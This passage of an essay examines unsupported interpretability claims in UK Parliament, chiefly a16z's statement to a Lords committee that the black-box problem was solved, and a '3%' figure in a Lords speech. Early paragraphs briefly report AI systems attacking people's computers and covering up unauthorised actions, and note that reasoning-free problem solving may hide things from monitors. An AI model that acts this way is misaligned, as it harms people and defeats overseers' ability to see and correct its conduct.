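Several of the newest methods try to put a model's internal activity directly into words, without labelling its parts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, that "they don't speak for themselves", because an expert has to interpret their output. The new method trains Claude to translate its own activity into readable text. This text is much easier to use, but a fluent translation can be wrong, and a reader may notice that less readily than they would notice that a chart is confusing.

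A related tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a model's activity at one layer would affect what comes later. It averages those measurements over many texts and uses the result to list the concepts the model is working with, including ones that never appear in its answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into groups and mostly discarding those that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments, described at a lab meeting. These tools are useful for naming and for parts of tracing, and they may help people notice a fault while a model is running, but they can't show that a model has no faults.

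On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. Over the past year, it had turned substantially towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. He does not say the original aim is impossible. His reasons for the change are mostly about urgency, and one is that models may be getting harder to check from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may see less of what matters.

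Another reason is the number of incidents that need explaining. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability researchers now help to work out afterwards why a model did such things, which nobody had been able to rule out in advance.

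## How the Lords committee handled the claim, and the lessons for technical evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee neither repeated nor rebutted a16z's claim that the black-box problem was resolved. The inquiry's main report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), treated the problem as unsolved and cited a16z only on other subjects. The claim had no visible effect on the report, but it apparently remains in the published evidence with no note to warn readers.

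### What the committee wrote about black boxes

The committee first raised the black-box problem while explaining how language models work. It wrote that people call the process a black box because it is "not always possible to trace exactly how a model uses a particular input" to produce an output. It added that efforts to improve this were under way.

A few pages later, the committee listed the weaknesses that made it unclear how soon anyone should use language models in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure. They included the difficulty of interpreting black-box processes, invented answers, bias and leaks of private data. The committee cited six submissions for this list, including those from Google and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. One footnote covers the whole list, so it is unclear which submissions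 raised the black-box problem. The committee also thought that some improvement in interpretability within three years was highly likely, which suggests that it did not consider the problem already solved.

The committee's phrase "not always possible" was too generous, because it suggests that people can usually trace how a large model reaches an answer. In early 2024, researchers could explain only fragments of what such models did. There is no sign that a16z caused the generous wording, since the committee's source for the passage was the charity Sense about Science. The committee was blunter in its chapter on risk, where it called language models "very complex and poorly understood". It also warned that if a model connected to the water or electricity network suddenly failed, the black box could make the failure extremely difficult to fix.

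The same chapter compares language models with ordinary software. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the committee that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find and fix faults quickly. The committee gave the example of a 2014 failure at a British air traffic control centre, where the bug was found within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think this kind of analysis was possible yet for language models. If he was right, a16z's argument about open code would not apply to open models.

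The committee cited a16z in nine footnotes, none of them about black boxes. They cover topics such as competition, the cost of computing for universities, the West's position against rival states, and the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from nearer problems. The committee quoted a16z directly only once, on regulatory capture, where a16z warned against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk".

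### What peers heard about open models

Peers had heard the objection to a16z's safety argument probably about a week before the firm's evidence arrived. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November records Baroness Harding asking whether the arguments for closed models and for open ones were simply self-serving. McDermid replied that openness does not help much if a system is "so complex that you cannot make any sense of it". He said that inspecting millions or billions of weights "will not tell me anything". He thought regulators should ask for information they could use, such as whether a model's training data resembled the cases it would be used on.

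At the same hearing, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued for openness without saying that anyone had solved the black-box problem. He argued that open models let many people test a technology in many settings and offer fixes. He also said that some companies' safety guardrails break soon after release "and we do not know why". His argument is close to a16z's, but it relies on people being able to test models rather than read them, so McDermid's objection weakens it much less.

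Adriano Koshiyama, who runs an auditing firm, gave a counterexample that applies even to Draief's version. Academics had published plenty of evidence that openly available facial recognition models were biased by race, gender and age, but it wasn't their job to fix the models. According to Koshiyama, nobody had fixed them, and people were still using them.

At the inquiry's first hearing, the committee had already heard a reason to doubt that explaining models would make regulation unnecessary. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September records Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, discussing the simpler systems behind social media. He said the individual models were often "quite explainable and understandable", but their builders could not necessarily foresee effects such as echo chambers. A regulator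 who fully understood such a model would still have had to monitor its effects when millions of people used it.

### Whether the claim influenced anyone

Some of the committee's conclusions agreed with a16z's views. The committee urged the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and it called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated. But other witnesses had argued for similar things. Ben Brooks of Stability AI proposed the competition objective in almost the words the committee used, and Lawrence had warned of regulatory capture in September. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that a16z changed anybody's mind.

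The committee went against the firm on safety. It recommended mandatory tests for the riskiest and most powerful models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a model from the market, though it wanted the tests designed so as not to shut out open developers. It would have had little reason to ask for such powers if it had believed a16z's claim and accepted what the firm inferred from it. The published record doesn't show whether any individual member believed the claim, but it contains no sign that the claim influenced the committee.

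### How Parliament treats written evidence

Anybody may answer a select committee's call for evidence. The committee accepts and publishes submissions it considers relevant, but publication does not mean it has checked their contents. In this inquiry the committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. The report names three staff who worked on it, and they could not have verified every technical statement they received.

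Witnesses who speak at hearings may correct the transcript, and a firm that has sent written evidence can correct it by writing to the clerk or submitting a further document. The committee published letters from ministers and regulators throughout the inquiry, so publishing a correction would have been routine. UK Parliament's list contains no letter to or from a16z. It also shows that the government responded to the report on 2 May 2024 and that the inquiry stayed open until 21 November. Casado's admission that the claim was wrong became public about a month after the government's response, so he and his firm had more than five months to correct their evidence while the inquiry was still open.

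Deliberately misleading a parliamentary committee can be contempt of Parliament, even without an oath. That charge is closer than Scott Alexander's word "perjury", which does not fit an unsworn document, but it would need evidence of intent. The firm's silence after June 2024 looks worse than the original claim, though leaving an old statement uncorrected is not the same as making a false one.

### A sentence the evidence supported

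The drafters could have described the research of 2023 accurately without much trouble. The following would have been true:

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into about 4,000 candidate features. A person could understand most of the features in a small sample. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the much larger models companies sell, or that it can establish that a model is safe.

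This version names the method and the model, so a peer could look up the study or ask a specialist about it. It describes how the researchers found parts of a small model that a person could recognise, and its last sentence gives the limits that matter most to a legislator. A drafter who wanted to sound more hopeful could have added that Anthropic thought the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, if they made clear that this was the company's forecast about its own work.

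A busy reader might prefer a one-line summary, such as "Researchers have begun to identify concepts inside very small language models, but they cannot yet explain how large ones reach their answers." This sentence is about as long as the original and needs no technical vocabulary, so lack of space does not justify the word "resolved".

The accurate version, however, would not have supported the firm's argument against heavy regulation, because the method had been shown to work only on a one-layer model. It would have helped a different part of a16z's case, that university researchers need open models because they cannot afford to train large ones. Somebody still had to try the method on bigger models, and academics could do that only with models whose weights they could get.

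### "Only 3%"

People who want stricter rules for AI also bring doubtful technical claims to Parliament. In *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a speech to the House on 29 January, Lord Clement-Jones said that even Anthropic's chief executive "admits that we understand only 3% of how current systems work". He was arguing for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He gave no source for the figure. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that no other speaker questioned it and that the minister did not mention it in her reply. Speakers had about four minutes each, which left little time to cite sources. Even so, Lord Strasburger told the House that one of his figures came from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, so listeners could try to find it.

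The origin of the 3% figure is uncertain. The most likely source is the 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that researchers had found more than 30 million features, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Somebody may have divided 30 million by a billion to get 3% and treated the result as a measure of understanding. Amodei may have done this himself in an interview, in which case Clement-Jones quoted him correctly and the problem is the number itself.

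The number is a very poor measure of understanding. The 30 million is a count of the patterns, or features, that one method picked out, and the billion is a guess. If the true total were ten billion, the same research would give 0.3 percent, with no change in how much anyone understood. The calculation also gives every feature equal weight and leaves out how features combine to produce an answer.

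Cammarata's and Hilton's percentages are just as hard to compare with this one, because specialists have no agreed unit of understanding. Using a percentage can also lead people to expect steady progress towards 100%, though nobody knows what 100% understanding would be.

Clement-Jones's broader point was sound. In his essay, Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and said they were right to be concerned. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that models are "not like code, where you can do formal verification", meaning a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. Clement-Jones could have quoted either remark instead of giving a figure, and his argument would be just as strong if the true figure, supposing there is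 one, were 1 percent or 10. a16z's conclusion depended on its false statement, so its error was more serious. But both claims reached Parliament without a source, and nobody there seems to have asked for one.

### Checks that would have helped

Asking for the study takes little effort. A clerk could have sent a16z a one-line email asking who had solved the black-box problem and on which model. The firm could not have given a good answer, because the best work available covered a single layer. Asking Clement-Jones for a study would have turned up either an interview or a division calculation.

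A small staff can't do this for 900 pages. They could begin with absolute statements that serve the sender's interests and that the rest of the submission depends on. A reader can see without technical training that a16z's sentence fits this description. The committee recognised the general problem, noting in its report that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or playing down risk.

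The next step is to compare the claim with other submissions to the same inquiry. Google and Microsoft both sell AI models and would have gained from being able to say they understood them, but the committee cited both companies as sources for a list of weaknesses that included the black-box problem. If an investor makes stronger claims about a technology than its makers do, a committee should ask the investor to explain the difference.

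The committee also had experts to consult. Its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, was a professor of computer science at Oxford and worked mainly on technical questions. The record does not show whether anyone pointed out the sentence to him, but he or McDermid could have dealt with it quickly.

In paragraph 49 of its report, the committee made a similar recommendation to the government. It wanted the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the regulators to build "red teaming, systematic challenge and external critique" into their policy work, so that they would not depend on a narrow group of private experts. Red teaming means appointing people to attack a proposal as an opponent would. The recommendation comes three paragraphs after the quotation from a16z about speculative claims of risk. The firm's own evidence is a good reason to apply the same scrutiny to claims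 of safety.

Committees could reasonably hesitate to apply this to the evidence they publish. They exist partly to hear contested opinions, and a clerk who rejected submissions for inaccuracy might end up rejecting unpopular ones. But a committee can publish a submission with a short note from its adviser saying that a factual statement is disputed and why. The witness could still make the argument, and later readers would know to be careful.

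Signatories are responsible for some of the checking. Someone who signs a letter because they support its general aim, as Carmack apparently did, need not verify all of it, but ought to read the parts that readers will accept on the signatory's word.

Casado could still correct the evidence, even though the inquiry has closed. He could send the clerk a two-sentence letter saying that the black-box problem was not resolved in 2023 and that the firm withdraws the statement. This would give the committee a reason to put a note beside LLM0114.
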